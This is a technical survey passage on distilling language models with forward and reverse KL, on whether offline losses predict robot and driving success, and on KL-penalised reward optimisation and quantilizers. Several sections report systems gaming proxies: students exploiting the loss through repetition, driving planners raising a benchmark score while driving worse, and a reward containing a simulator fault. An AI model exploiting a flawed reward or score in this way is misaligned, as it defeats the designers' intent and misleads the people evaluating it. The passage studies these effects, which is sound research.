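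Gu and colleagues also found that some students exploited the loss by writing repeated phrases, to which the teacher gave a high probability. This can happen even when the loss is computed correctly. Suppose a student always writes the same 1,000-token text, which soon gets stuck in a loop. Its reverse KL is minus the log of the teacher's probability for that text. If getting into the loop contributes 20 nats and each repeated token adds 0.01, the total is about 30 nats. A student that writes sensible, varied text of the same length with a reverse KL of 0.05 nats per token has a total of 50, so the looping student has the lower loss. Gu and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing some of the teacher's probabilities into the student's when generating training text.

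*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets the designer choose any divergence and train on any mixture of fixed and student-written text. On summarisation, translation and arithmetic, training on the student's own text improved students about twice as much as common distillation methods did. The summarisation and arithmetic results used forward KL, so on-policy training worked well on those tasks without reverse KL.

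In the summarisation experiments, moving from forward to reverse KL made the summaries less varied and often better, especially at a sampling temperature of 1. The differences in quality shrank at lower temperatures, so a designer may get some of reverse KL's benefit by training with forward KL and sampling at a lower temperature.

### What each direction does to entropy

In October 2026, Zucchet and Linderman tested the effects of divergence and text source separately, starting with a toy language model. Each context is a random list of 128 numbers, which a single matrix of weights turns into probabilities for 64 tokens. The teacher has its own distribution for each context. The choice of divergence hardly matters when there are few contexts, because the student can copy the teacher's distribution for every one. As the number of contexts grows, the student has to compromise between them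 because they all share the same weights.

They prove that when forward KL is at a local minimum,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL,

where all three are averages over contexts. The proof uses the scores, or logits, that a language model converts into probabilities. If z(a) is the score of token a, then log q(a) = z(a) − log Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training could multiply all the scores by a number slightly above 1, and at a minimum this can't change the loss to first order. That is only true if Σ p(a)z(a) and Σ q(a)z(a) have the same average. Substituting log q(a) + log Z for z(a) then gives

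−Σ q(a) log q(a) = −Σ p(a) log q(a),

again on average over contexts. The left side is the student's entropy, and the right side is its log loss, which equals the teacher's entropy plus forward KL.

When a student is trained to a minimum of forward KL, its average log loss on the training text equals its entropy, which is the log loss it would have if its own probabilities were correct. The student is therefore neither overconfident nor underconfident on average, at least on that text, which is a weak form of calibration. A student with lower entropy than its teacher on the same text must be overconfident, because no predictor's average log loss can be below the teacher's entropy.

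Suppose a student model is too small to distinguish two prompts, so it gives the same next-word probabilities after both. The teacher's next word is usually "the" or "a" after one prompt and "the" or "an" after the other.

| | "the" | "a" | "an" | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, one prompt | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.742 |
| Teacher, other prompt | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.495 | 0.742 |
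| Best student under forward KL | 0.495 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 1.043 |
| Best student under reverse KL | 0.779 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.682 |

A student trained with forward KL averages the teacher's probabilities across the two prompts, so it writes "a" or "an" in the wrong place about a quarter of the time. The remaining forward KL is 0.301 nats, which equals the amount by which the student's entropy exceeds the teacher's. A student trained with reverse KL favours "the", which is acceptable after both prompts.

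Reverse KL can also raise entropy. If the teacher answers "yes" 90% of the time after one prompt and "no" 90% of the time after the other, neither answer is likely after both prompts. Under both forward and reverse KL, the student then gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so its entropy is 0.693 nats, compared with 0.325 for the teacher. In the toy model, reverse KL lowered entropy until there were too many contexts or the teacher's choices were too spread out, and then raised it.

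Zucchet and Linderman then trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using three larger models as teachers, all from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and whether the training text came from the student or the teacher. Training on the student's own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. So the low entropy that people associate with on-policy distillation seems to come from reverse KL. They ran each setting only once, but the pattern was the same in all of them.

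### The four combinations on mathematics problems

Zhao and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on all four combinations, with teachers of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They compared training on the first 128 tokens of each answer with training on up to 4,096 tokens. The table shows results for the smaller teacher on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Text | KL | Accuracy, 128 tokens | Accuracy, 4,096 tokens | At least one of three answers correct, 4,096 tokens | Average answer length, 4,096 tokens |
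| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student's | Forward | 34.3% | 46.4% | 60.7% | 2,031 |
| Student's | Reverse | 42.7% | 47.4% | 60.0% | 8,189 |
| Teacher's | Forward | 37.7% | 42.1% | 57.1% | 6,257 |
| Teacher's | Reverse | 41.3% | 43.5% | 56.1% | 7,951 |

Averaged over both teachers and four sets of problems, reverse KL raised accuracy by 3.7 points with short training and 1.2 points with long training. It didn't raise the share of problems that the student solved at least once in several attempts, and with long training that share was slightly lower. The source of the training text hardly affected accuracy in short training, but in long training, using the student's own text raised accuracy by 3.6 points. These comparisons used equal numbers of training steps. With equal computation, the teacher's text can be the better choice, because the designer can generate it once and reuse it.

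The long answers are a more serious problem than these differences. The limit was 8,192 tokens, so an average of 8,189 means that nearly every answer ran to the limit. Almost half of those answers were correct, so the student must often have solved the problem and then kept writing. Its entropy had also fallen almost to zero. The kind of repetition that Gu and colleagues saw could explain both the long answers and the low entropy.

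Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by starting with short training texts and lengthening them only while the student's entropy stayed above a threshold. With reverse KL on the student's text, this schedule raised accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 61.4% and shortened the average answer to 1,049 tokens. By comparison, switching from forward to reverse KL at the full length raised accuracy by 1 point.

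They also continued training some students with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. When this followed long distillation on the student's own text, the reverse-KL student's accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 45% to 36%, while the forward-KL student's rose from about 40% to 45%. Reinforcement learning needs some variety in the student's attempts, because it learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones. A designer who plans to use reinforcement learning after distillation may therefore do better to start with the less accurate student.

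The ranking is different in pretraining, where a model learns to predict general text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student with 546 million parameters reached a log loss of 2.42 nats per token with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. This is compatible with the mathematics results, because forward KL minimises almost the same quantity as log loss, and log loss is a weak indicator of the quality of text the student generates.

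### Combining the two directions

Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, focus on positions where the teacher is uncertain. On hard competition problems, 18.5% of the tokens written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher came from positions with high entropy, compared with 6.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with reverse KL on its own text. They argue that several next steps are often valid at these positions, so the student has lost useful alternatives.

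The method uses reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8. The paper compares it with several alternatives, all trained on the student's own text. The results below are for the 1.7-billion-parameter student on MATH500.

| Loss | Average accuracy | At least one of eight answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 67.2% | 85.0% |
| Reverse KL | 67.8% | 84.8% |
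| Reverse KL and a bonus for high entropy | 66.9% | 86.0% |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL everywhere | 67.6% | 86.2% |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL at a random fifth of positions | 67.3% | 84.8% |
| Reverse KL, plus forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 68.7% | 87.6% |

Forward and reverse KL differed here by 0.6 points in accuracy, equivalent to three problems in 500. The combined loss was best on both measures, and its advantage was larger for a 4-billion-parameter student. Across six sets of problems, that student's average accuracy was 1.8 points higher with the combined loss than with reverse KL alone, and the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts was 5.1 points higher.

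The entropy bonus kept the student's entropy about as high as the combined loss did, but left the student further from the teacher at uncertain positions. So the student needs the right alternatives, which extra randomness doesn't supply. Some of the combined loss's benefit might also come from how Jin and colleagues computed its two terms. The reverse-KL term used only the token the student had written, while the forward-KL term used the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, which gives the student more information at each position.

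They also argue that reverse KL makes training unstable when the teacher is uncertain. In a toy task with 80 options, the student's most likely option changed 84 times on average with an uncertain teacher and 7 times with a confident one. Some of this difference is harmless, because the two highest peaks they built into the uncertain teacher's distribution differed by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 1.9 for the confident teacher, so even a good copy of the uncertain teacher could easily switch between them.

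Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs*, combine the directions on fixed text. Their loss raises the student's probability for a recorded token when the student underestimates it. At each position they also take one token from the student and lower its probability if the student gives it more than the teacher does. This brings in a little of the student's own behaviour without the computation needed to generate whole answers.

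A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained with log loss on a 7-billion-parameter teacher's answers averaged 26.3% accuracy over six sets of reasoning problems. Reverse KL gave 26.2%, Jensen-Shannon divergence 26.4%, and the hybrid 30.2%. With a 3-billion-parameter student, reverse KL scored 32.4%, about three points below log loss on the teacher's answers. Reverse KL therefore does not always have an advantage in accuracy, and on fixed text it may have none.

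### Learning from the student's own errors

On-policy training uses the teacher's predictions in situations that the student's own mistakes create, which was its main advantage in the experiments with noisy teachers. But these predictions may be of little use if the teacher continues from the mistake. Suppose a student writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and then starts to add 10. The teacher may well give "64" a high probability as the next token, so a student that also writes "64" has a low loss on that token.

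Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correcting or Continuing?* by training a student on problems it often fails. The student was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and its main teacher had 4 billion parameters. From 8,000 problems, they selected 1,034 that the student solved at most 75% of the time, and trained on 904 of them. They varied the direction of the KL divergence and how much of the student could change, from a small added prompt to all its weights. The divergence kept falling during training, but accuracy on held-out problems also fell in all eight configurations they counted.

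If each configuration were equally likely to improve or decline, all eight would go the same way only 0.8% of the time. But this assumes the configurations are independent. The main test had just 30 problems, and the untrained student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% on repeated runs. Several configurations compared with the same unusually high baseline score could therefore all seem to get worse. Three repeats of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. The experiments are good evidence that this training didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

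The same software did improve a weaker student on easier problems, raising a 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 school mathematics problems. This shows that the software worked, but because the student, teacher and problems all changed at once, it doesn't show which change mattered.

Yang and colleagues suggest that supervision after an error can reinforce it. But the wrong step itself follows correct text, so the teacher can still make that step less likely. The problem may be that text after the mistake makes up most of the loss. If a student makes its mistake at token 500 of a 5,000-token answer, nine-tenths of the tokens in the loss come after it, so the average KL can fall a long way without the mistake becoming much less likely.

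### Confidence and self-distillation

In *self-distillation*, the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given extra information, such as a worked solution. The student has to match the teacher's probabilities without that information. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, asked models to state their confidence in each answer. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 31.0% of science questions right with an average stated confidence of 89.7%. After one form of self-distillation, it got 49.1% right with an average stated confidence of 97.2%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 points, but the model was still badly overconfident.

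Their explanation is that the teacher's confidence is justified because the teacher is given the solution, while the student copies that confidence without having the solution. They therefore replaced the confidence in the training target with the student's own measured success rate. The new model's average stated confidence fell to 38.2%, 11.8 points below its accuracy. With another form of self-distillation, confidence was only 3.3 points below accuracy. They kept the same divergence throughout, so the improvement came from changing what the student copied.

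This experiment doesn't compare forward with reverse KL, and a method's description can name the wrong one. Zucchet and Linderman report that one popular self-distillation method was described as using reverse KL in the paper that introduced it, but its code uses forward KL. Gu and colleagues reported better calibration with reverse KL than with standard distillation, which we wouldn't expect from the entropy argument. But they also trained the student on its own text, so the direction of KL may not be the reason.

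The effects on entropy can build up in self-distillation. When Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions with reverse KL, its entropy collapsed. They derived each new teacher from the student, so each drop in the student's entropy carried over to the next teacher. Forward KL has the opposite problem with a fixed teacher. In *E2-OPSD*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that the student's entropy rose above the teacher's and stayed there. This is unsurprising given the entropy identity, because a student without the solution can't fully match a teacher that has it, so some forward KL always remains.

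Liu and colleagues choose the direction of KL at each token, using forward KL when the student's entropy is below the teacher's and reverse KL when it is above. Their full method beat ordinary self-distillation by up to 4.3 points on mathematics. It also replaced the worked solution with a solved example of a similar problem, so we can't attribute the whole gain to switching between KL directions.

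### Covering modes and seeking one

People often summarise these results by saying that a student trained with forward KL covers all the teacher's modes, while one trained with reverse KL concentrates on a single mode. A mode is a peak in a distribution, which might correspond to one of several ways to solve a problem. The usual illustration uses a student that can only output one bell curve, as in the left-right obstacle example.

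The claim about reverse KL is exactly right for a student that can represent only one mode. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, considers a teacher whose modes don't overlap. A student that copies one mode perfectly has a reverse KL of −log w, where w is the share of the teacher's probability in that mode, and missing the other modes adds nothing to it. With two modes of weight 0.6 and 0.4, the reverse KL is 0.51 nats for copying the larger and 0.92 nats for copying the smaller.

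If the student can't copy either mode perfectly, its loss is −log w plus a term for its errors within the mode. The smaller mode then gives the lower loss if its error term is at least 0.41 nats smaller. Reverse KL therefore favours the mode that is easiest to copy, which may not be the one the teacher produces most often. Christiano's block-stacking robot is an extreme case, because it could copy only the person's failures.

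A language model choosing its next token has no such limit, because it can assign any probabilities to the tokens in its vocabulary. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, split reverse KL into a term for fitting the teacher and a term that rewards the student's entropy. If the entropy term is multiplied by a weight w, the best student gives each token a probability proportional to p^(1/w), where p is the teacher's probability for that token. With w = 1, which is ordinary reverse KL, the best student copies the teacher exactly, including every mode. With w = 0.5, teacher probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31 in the student.

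A student may lose modes because it hasn't trained for long enough. Suppose a teacher is equally likely to start a solution with "factor" or "expand", but the student gives "expand" a probability of only 0.0001. The gradient of forward KL on the student's score for "expand" has a size of about 0.5, the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities. For reverse KL it is about 0.0009, more than 500 times smaller. Both losses have the same minimum, but reverse KL takes far longer to restore an option whose probability has fallen close to zero.

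*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the two directions of KL divergence reach the same solution after enough training, but argues that real students are too small and trained too briefly for this to hold. The article example above shows the effect of size, because even with unlimited training the student gave "a" and "an" less probability than the teacher did on average.

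Sampling makes it even harder for the student to relearn tokens it has almost stopped producing. Many on-policy methods use only the token the student wrote, and this student would write "expand" once in 10,000 attempts. Song and Zheng point out that lowering the probability of a bad token doesn't indicate which token should replace it, and that the freed probability mostly goes to tokens the student already rates as likely. Comparing the two models' probabilities for every token, or at least for the teacher's most probable tokens, avoids this problem.

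The source of the training text can also change how varied a student's answers are, even when the loss stays the same. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with log loss, either on its own answers, choosing correct ones where possible, or on a larger teacher's. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, training on the student's own answers gave higher average accuracy (11.1% compared with 8.7%), but training on the teacher's answers let the student solve more problems at least once in 64 attempts (46.7% compared with 41.7%). The teacher's answers probably included some solution methods that the student wouldn't have found by itself.

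Forward KL pushes a student to cover every mode, but a student that is too small can do so only by spreading its probability, and some of that probability goes to outputs the teacher wouldn't produce. In the article example, forward KL gave 25% to the correct rarer word and 25% to the wrong one. Higher entropy therefore doesn't prove that a student has kept the teacher's alternatives. In Zhao and colleagues' short training runs, the forward-KL student had higher entropy than the reverse-KL student, but the number of problems it solved at least once was no higher.

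## Correlation studies: does a low loss predict good behaviour?

Measuring how well a robot policy works requires running it many times and resetting the scene after each attempt. Computing its loss on recordings takes far less work, so many researchers compare policies by their loss on *held-out* traces, which are expert traces kept out of training. To test this method, researchers compute the held-out loss of each policy in a trained set, run each one many times, and check whether the policies with lower loss perform better.

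The held-out loss comes from an *open-loop* test. The policy proposes an action for a recorded situation, and the next recorded situation follows regardless of that action. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions determine what it faces next. Only a closed-loop test includes the consequences of the policy's own mistakes, which can grow exponentially from a tiny open-loop error.

These studies usually report Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. To compute it, we rank the n policies from lowest to highest loss and from lowest to highest success. If d is the difference between a policy's two ranks, and there are no ties, then

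ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

ρ is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if they are opposite. A useful loss has a ρ near −1, because a low loss should go with high success.

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five simulated robot policies trained on growing shares of the same data. In each ranking, 1 is the lowest value.

| Share of data | Success rate | Rank by success | Rank by squared error | Rank by critical-interval error |
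| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10.8% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 40% | 17.9% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 60% | 17.5% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 20.0% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 100% | 18.8% | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Ranking the policies by success and by squared error gives the same order, except that the last two swap places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Choosing the policy with the lowest squared error would select the one that succeeds least often. For the error in the last column, ρ is −0.70.

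### Errors at the moments that matter

Huang and colleagues use the example of a robot moving a bottle to explain why squared error fails. The gripper has to line up closely with the bottle to grasp it, but can then carry it along many paths. Carrying takes up much of the recording, and a good policy may carry the bottle quite differently from the demonstrator. Most of the measured error can therefore come from movements that hardly affect success.

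Critical-interval error counts only the short intervals in which accuracy decides the outcome. A vision-language model finds these intervals in each held-out video, using the same instructions for every task. It first scans the whole video and then inspects frames 0.1 to 0.25 seconds apart around each possible boundary. It marks roughly the last 5 cm before the robot touches an object, the last 10 cm before a target that requires careful placement, and any visibly risky handling. It leaves out free movement, waiting and most retreats, and if the demonstrator tried something several times, it keeps only the last attempt.

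The method also averages overlapping predictions of the same action, as the robot does when it runs, and lets a predicted movement come slightly earlier or later than the demonstrated one.

Across 27 simulated policies that differed in design, size, data and length of training, the rank correlation with success was −0.87 for critical-interval error and −0.61 for squared error. Restricting squared error to the critical intervals, without the other adjustments, gave −0.78. The policy with the lowest squared error succeeded in 10.8% of runs, while the policy with the lowest critical-interval error succeeded in 53.3%, the highest rate of the 27.

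The last four policies in the table could easily have finished in another order. Each success rate comes from 240 runs, so its standard error is about 2.5 percentage points near 18%, and these four policies' critical-interval errors differ by less than 1%. The finding that squared error ranks the weakest policy first is clearer. The figure of −0.87 may slightly overstate the correlation, because it uses the settings that worked best on these same policies, although nearby settings did almost as well.

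Huang and colleagues also tested the policies under conditions that differed from the training data, using held-out demonstrations from those new conditions. The last two columns show how many percentage points of success a designer would lose by choosing the policy with the lowest error instead of the most successful one.

| New conditions | ρ, squared error | ρ, critical-interval error | Loss, squared error | Loss, critical-interval error |
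| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object positions | −0.77 | −0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Backgrounds and table textures | −0.68 | −0.66 | 12.5 | 1.4 |
| Tasks | −0.36 | −0.69 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The correlation for critical-interval error was weaker than in the main test when the scene looked different, and both correlations were weaker when the task was new. Many policies almost never succeeded under those conditions, so there was little difference in success to predict.

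On a real robot arm, the team compared four policies in each of eight settings. Ranking the policies by critical-interval error gave the correct order in four settings, and ranking them by squared error did so in one. A random order of four policies is correct one time in 24. In half of the settings, different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations, and the correlations there were weaker and less consistent. For unplugging a charger in new surroundings, the worst of the four policies had the lowest error on both measures. A policy that has learned one person's style can have a high error on another person's demonstrations and still do the task well.

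### Checkpoints from one training run

Designers also use held-out loss to decide when to stop training. Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024) describes a test of this with LeRobot, an open-source robotics library. On PushT, the block-pushing task, a diffusion policy succeeded in 61% of runs after 40,000 training steps. Late in training (the article gives both 80,000 and 90,000 steps), success had fallen to about 50%, a relative drop of 18%, while squared error on held-out demonstrations had risen by less than 3%.

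By contrast, squared error ranked the five checkpoints that Huang and colleagues took from a single run in exact order of success rate. Their policy was still improving quickly, with success rising from 7.5% to 27.5% while squared error fell by 31%. Squared error may therefore be a good guide to early progress but a poor one once it levels off.

The diffusion policy's own training loss was more misleading. Between 20,000 and 50,000 steps, it more than doubled on held-out demonstrations while success rose from 40% to 63%. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, also found that the held-out loss of policies for a real robot arm rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the actions they finally produced fell by up to 29%.

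This loss is the network's average error in repairing demonstrated actions after different amounts of noise are added to them. Cowling's explanation is that a network trained for a long time pulls noisy actions strongly towards those in its training data. On a new demonstration, many of the individual repairs are wrong, but the full sequence can still end at a suitable action. Stopping training when the held-out loss was lowest would have ended all of these runs a tenth of the way through.

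### A failure that no demonstration contains

Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. He compared the action error of 82 policies with their success in 930 runs on the robot. For ACT, a regression policy that predicts actions in chunks, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.88, about as strong as the headline result for critical intervals.

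But more demonstrations lower the held-out error and also raise success, which alone could produce the correlation. When Cowling simulated success rates that depended only on the number of demonstrations, the expected correlation between error and success was −0.89. Among ACT policies trained on the same demonstrations, the observed correlation was +0.28, well within the range expected by chance. The held-out error contained almost no information about success beyond the amount of training data, which the designer already knew.

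Error was a worse predictor of success when comparing different kinds of policy. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success rate was +0.90, so the kinds with lower errors generally succeeded less. A diffusion policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its resting position.

Held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. Many recordings began with a pause, when staying still was the correct action. When Cowling cut these pauses from the training data, success for matched diffusion policies rose from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70. The test room was also darker than the recordings, which contributed to the failure. Under brighter light, the original diffusion policies started moving in 16 of 50 runs instead of 2.

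Part of the +0.90 correlation comes from how he measured error. He scored ACT on its next 100 actions and the diffusion policies on their next 24, and distant actions are harder to predict. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared more fairly because he scored both on 50 actions. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%. Counting only runs in which the arm moved, the rates were 71% and 73%. Across all the SmolVLA policies, the correlation between error and success in those runs was −0.81. Held-out error therefore seems to reflect skill somewhat when the robot is in a situation like those in the demonstrations.

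### Driving scores

In driving, the traditional open-loop measure is *displacement error*, the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this error with published closed-loop scores from Bench2Drive, a benchmark in which simulated traffic reacts to the car. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven planners (systems that choose the car's path), but the values in its table give −0.14. With only seven planners, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

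One reason may be that avoiding a crash often takes only a small change of path. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) trained a driving model partly on situations that its own predictions had led to. When replanning every second, it collided in 2.00% of runs, compared with 2.74% for a model trained only on recordings. The two models had the same displacement error.

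NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, comes closer to a closed-loop test. The planner sees a recorded situation and produces a four-second plan. A simulated car then follows the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner can't revise its plan, and the others don't react. The score is

collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort)/12,

where each term runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. The first two terms measure avoiding at-fault collisions and staying on the road. This composite isn't a distance from the expert. Like the selective similarity metrics discussed earlier, it depends on somebody deciding which aspects of behaviour matter.

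Wang and colleagues found eight planners with both a NAVSIM composite and a Bench2Drive score. The table shows their rank correlations, along with results from *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 20 checkpoints of its own planner. A positive correlation is good here because higher values of these measures are better.

| Measure | Eight published planners | 20 iPad checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
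| Composite | 0.90 | Positive |
| Progress | 0.83 | Positive |
| Time-to-collision | 0.59 | Negative |
| Collision | 0.45 | Negative |
| Comfort | No ranking, as all scored at least 99.9% | Negative |

The composite still put some planners in the wrong order. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, and the top two planners swapped places. Wang and colleagues argue that SafeDrive drives too cautiously and loses points on Bench2Drive for being slow. This is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of the Bench2Drive score used here leaves out penalties for slow driving. SafeDrive also had the third-highest progress of the eight planners, ahead of two that beat it in the closed-loop test.

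Progress surprisingly predicted closed-loop driving better than collisions did, but the two measures overlap. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that NAVSIM counts progress as zero if the plan fails the collision or road check. A planner can therefore raise its reported progress by crashing less, without driving any further. This happened with the planner NoRD, whose reported progress rose after further training even though its plans became slower and shorter.

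The samples are also too small to rank the measures with confidence. The approximate 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are 0.53 to 0.98 for the composite, 0.30 to 0.97 for progress and −0.37 to 0.88 for collisions. Removing SafeDrive alone would raise the collision correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67. The same model's Bench2Drive score can also change by about five points between simulation runs with different random seeds.

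The choice of planners also affects the correlations. Only eight of the 15 planners in the survey had complete results, which required published scores on both benchmarks. Their collision scores all lay between 97.8% and 99.5%. A measure can't separate planners that do almost equally well on it, so a low correlation in this group doesn't mean that collisions are unimportant. If the group had included planners that crashed often, the collision measure might have predicted their poor results well.

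Guo and colleagues avoided differences between designs by comparing checkpoints of two versions of one planner. They suggest the collision measures correlated negatively because replayed traffic doesn't react to the car, and comfort did because Bench2Drive's many hazards require sudden braking. However, they chose the checkpoints after training had stabilised, when the remaining differences may be mostly noise. If one version also drove better overall, any measure that differed between the versions would show a correlation.

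### Training on the measure

Most of these comparisons used policies that had not been trained on the measure under study. A measure that predicts success among such policies may stop doing so once policies are trained on it. Critical-interval error, for example, predicts success among policies that learned from whole demonstrations and can already carry a bottle from one place to another. A policy trained only on the critical intervals would not be trained to carry the bottle between them, and might never reach the second interval.

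The iPad planner trained on the composite, learning to predict that score for its candidate plans and choose the plan with the highest prediction. The composite still correlated positively with closed-loop driving. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of optimising for the composite more directly by comparing planners before and after developers optimised them for the NAVSIM composite or something close to it.

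The composite score gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. This was confirmed with 42 pairs of plans that were alike in every scored respect, except that one plan in each pair drove an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic direction. Their scores differed by an average of 0.00002. Optimised planners sometimes got worse in this respect. After reinforcement learning, the smaller version of the ReCogDrive planner improved its composite score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its score for driving in the right direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Its planned path also became much less smooth, and the measure of its heading changes more than tripled.

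They then ran five planners in a closed loop in two ways, replanning every half second. In one, a simulated controller steered the car along each plan as closely as it could. In the other, the car moved exactly as planned. The table shows how much optimisation changed the composite computed from these runs.

| Planner | With a controller | Exactly as planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReCogDrive, smaller | +0.218 | −0.236 |
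| ReCogDrive, larger | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

All five gains carried over to closed-loop driving with a controller, which NAVSIM uses, but three became declines without one. This is probably because the controller smooths out abrupt commands, so those planners never had to learn to avoid them, although Zhu and colleagues haven't isolated the cause. When the car followed each plan exactly, optimisation raised the number of times Qwen-Drive left the road from 26 to 111 in 288 scenes. Its individual plans usually included slowing down, but each new plan tended to set a higher speed than the previous one had predicted.

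NoRD improved on most of the measured behaviours, so optimising an incomplete score doesn't always do harm. It started with a low score, which left more room for real improvement. It also chooses from a fixed list of paths derived from human driving, which may have limited how strange its plans could become. The study didn't recompute the correlation with Bench2Drive after optimisation, so we don't know whether it would still be 0.90.

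*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) compares the accuracy of learned scorers before and during optimisation. The scorers learn from human or simulated preferences, and planners search for actions that the scorers rate highly. On a drawer task, one scorer had an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out data, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. On another task, the scorer's correlation was only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. The paper concludes that designers need to check a scorer on the proposals it will be used to choose between.

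## What happens when a distance limits a system that pursues another goal

Designers also use a distance from the expert as a limit. The system pursues a reward, minus a penalty for behaving differently from a trusted policy. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a standard way to train chatbots, often works like this. A reward model learns to predict people's ratings of answers. The language model then learns to maximize the predicted rating of its answers minus a multiple of its KL divergence from the *base model*, the model before this training. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and designers hope it stays accurate for answers that the base model might plausibly have written.

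Training a system for reward tends to find behaviour that scores well and that the distance undercounts, whereas a learner that only imitates gains nothing from such behaviour.

### Score minus a distance

Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, proposed a family of compromises between imitating a person and maximising a score. The system first learns p(a), an estimate of the probability that the person takes action a. It then chooses its own probabilities q(a) to maximise

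Σ q(a)s(a) − γD(q, p),

where s(a) is the score of action a, γ sets the weight of the penalty, and D is the Rényi divergence of order α:

D(q, p) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ q(a)[q(a)/p(a)]^(α − 1).

The Rényi divergence becomes reverse KL as its order α approaches 1. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the system's probability of taking an action and the person's. Higher orders give more weight to actions that the system takes much more often than the person does.

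At order 1, the best policy multiplies the person's probability for each action by an exponential of its score. To show this, let Z = Σ p(a)e^(s(a)/γ) and define

q*(a) = p(a)e^(s(a)/γ)/Z.

Taking logarithms gives s(a) = γ log[q*(a)/p(a)] + γ log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms in p(a) cancel and leave

γ log Z − γ Σ q(a) log[q(a)/q*(a)].

The sum is the reverse KL between q and q*, so q* is the best policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats p as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. Training with a KL penalty is therefore still imitation, but the target is the person's distribution reweighted by the reward.

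At infinite order, the distance depends only on the largest ratio of the system's probability for an action to the person's. If the limit caps this ratio at c, the system can make any action up to c times as likely as the person does. It scores highest by giving the best-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities sum to 1. The result is a *quantilizer*, which samples from the best-scoring 1/c of the person's behaviour.

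*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the best policy q for orders α in between. When the designer limits the divergence, q(a) is proportional to p(a) times (s(a) − t)^(1/(α − 1)) for actions that score above a threshold t, and zero for the rest.

Suppose a driver behind a slower car has five options, and a simulator awards points for each. The points are accurate except for cutting across the grass, which earns 10 because of a timing fault and is really worth 0. Each of the last three columns shows the policy with the highest average points when the designer limits the divergence of that column's order to log 5, or 1.61 nats.

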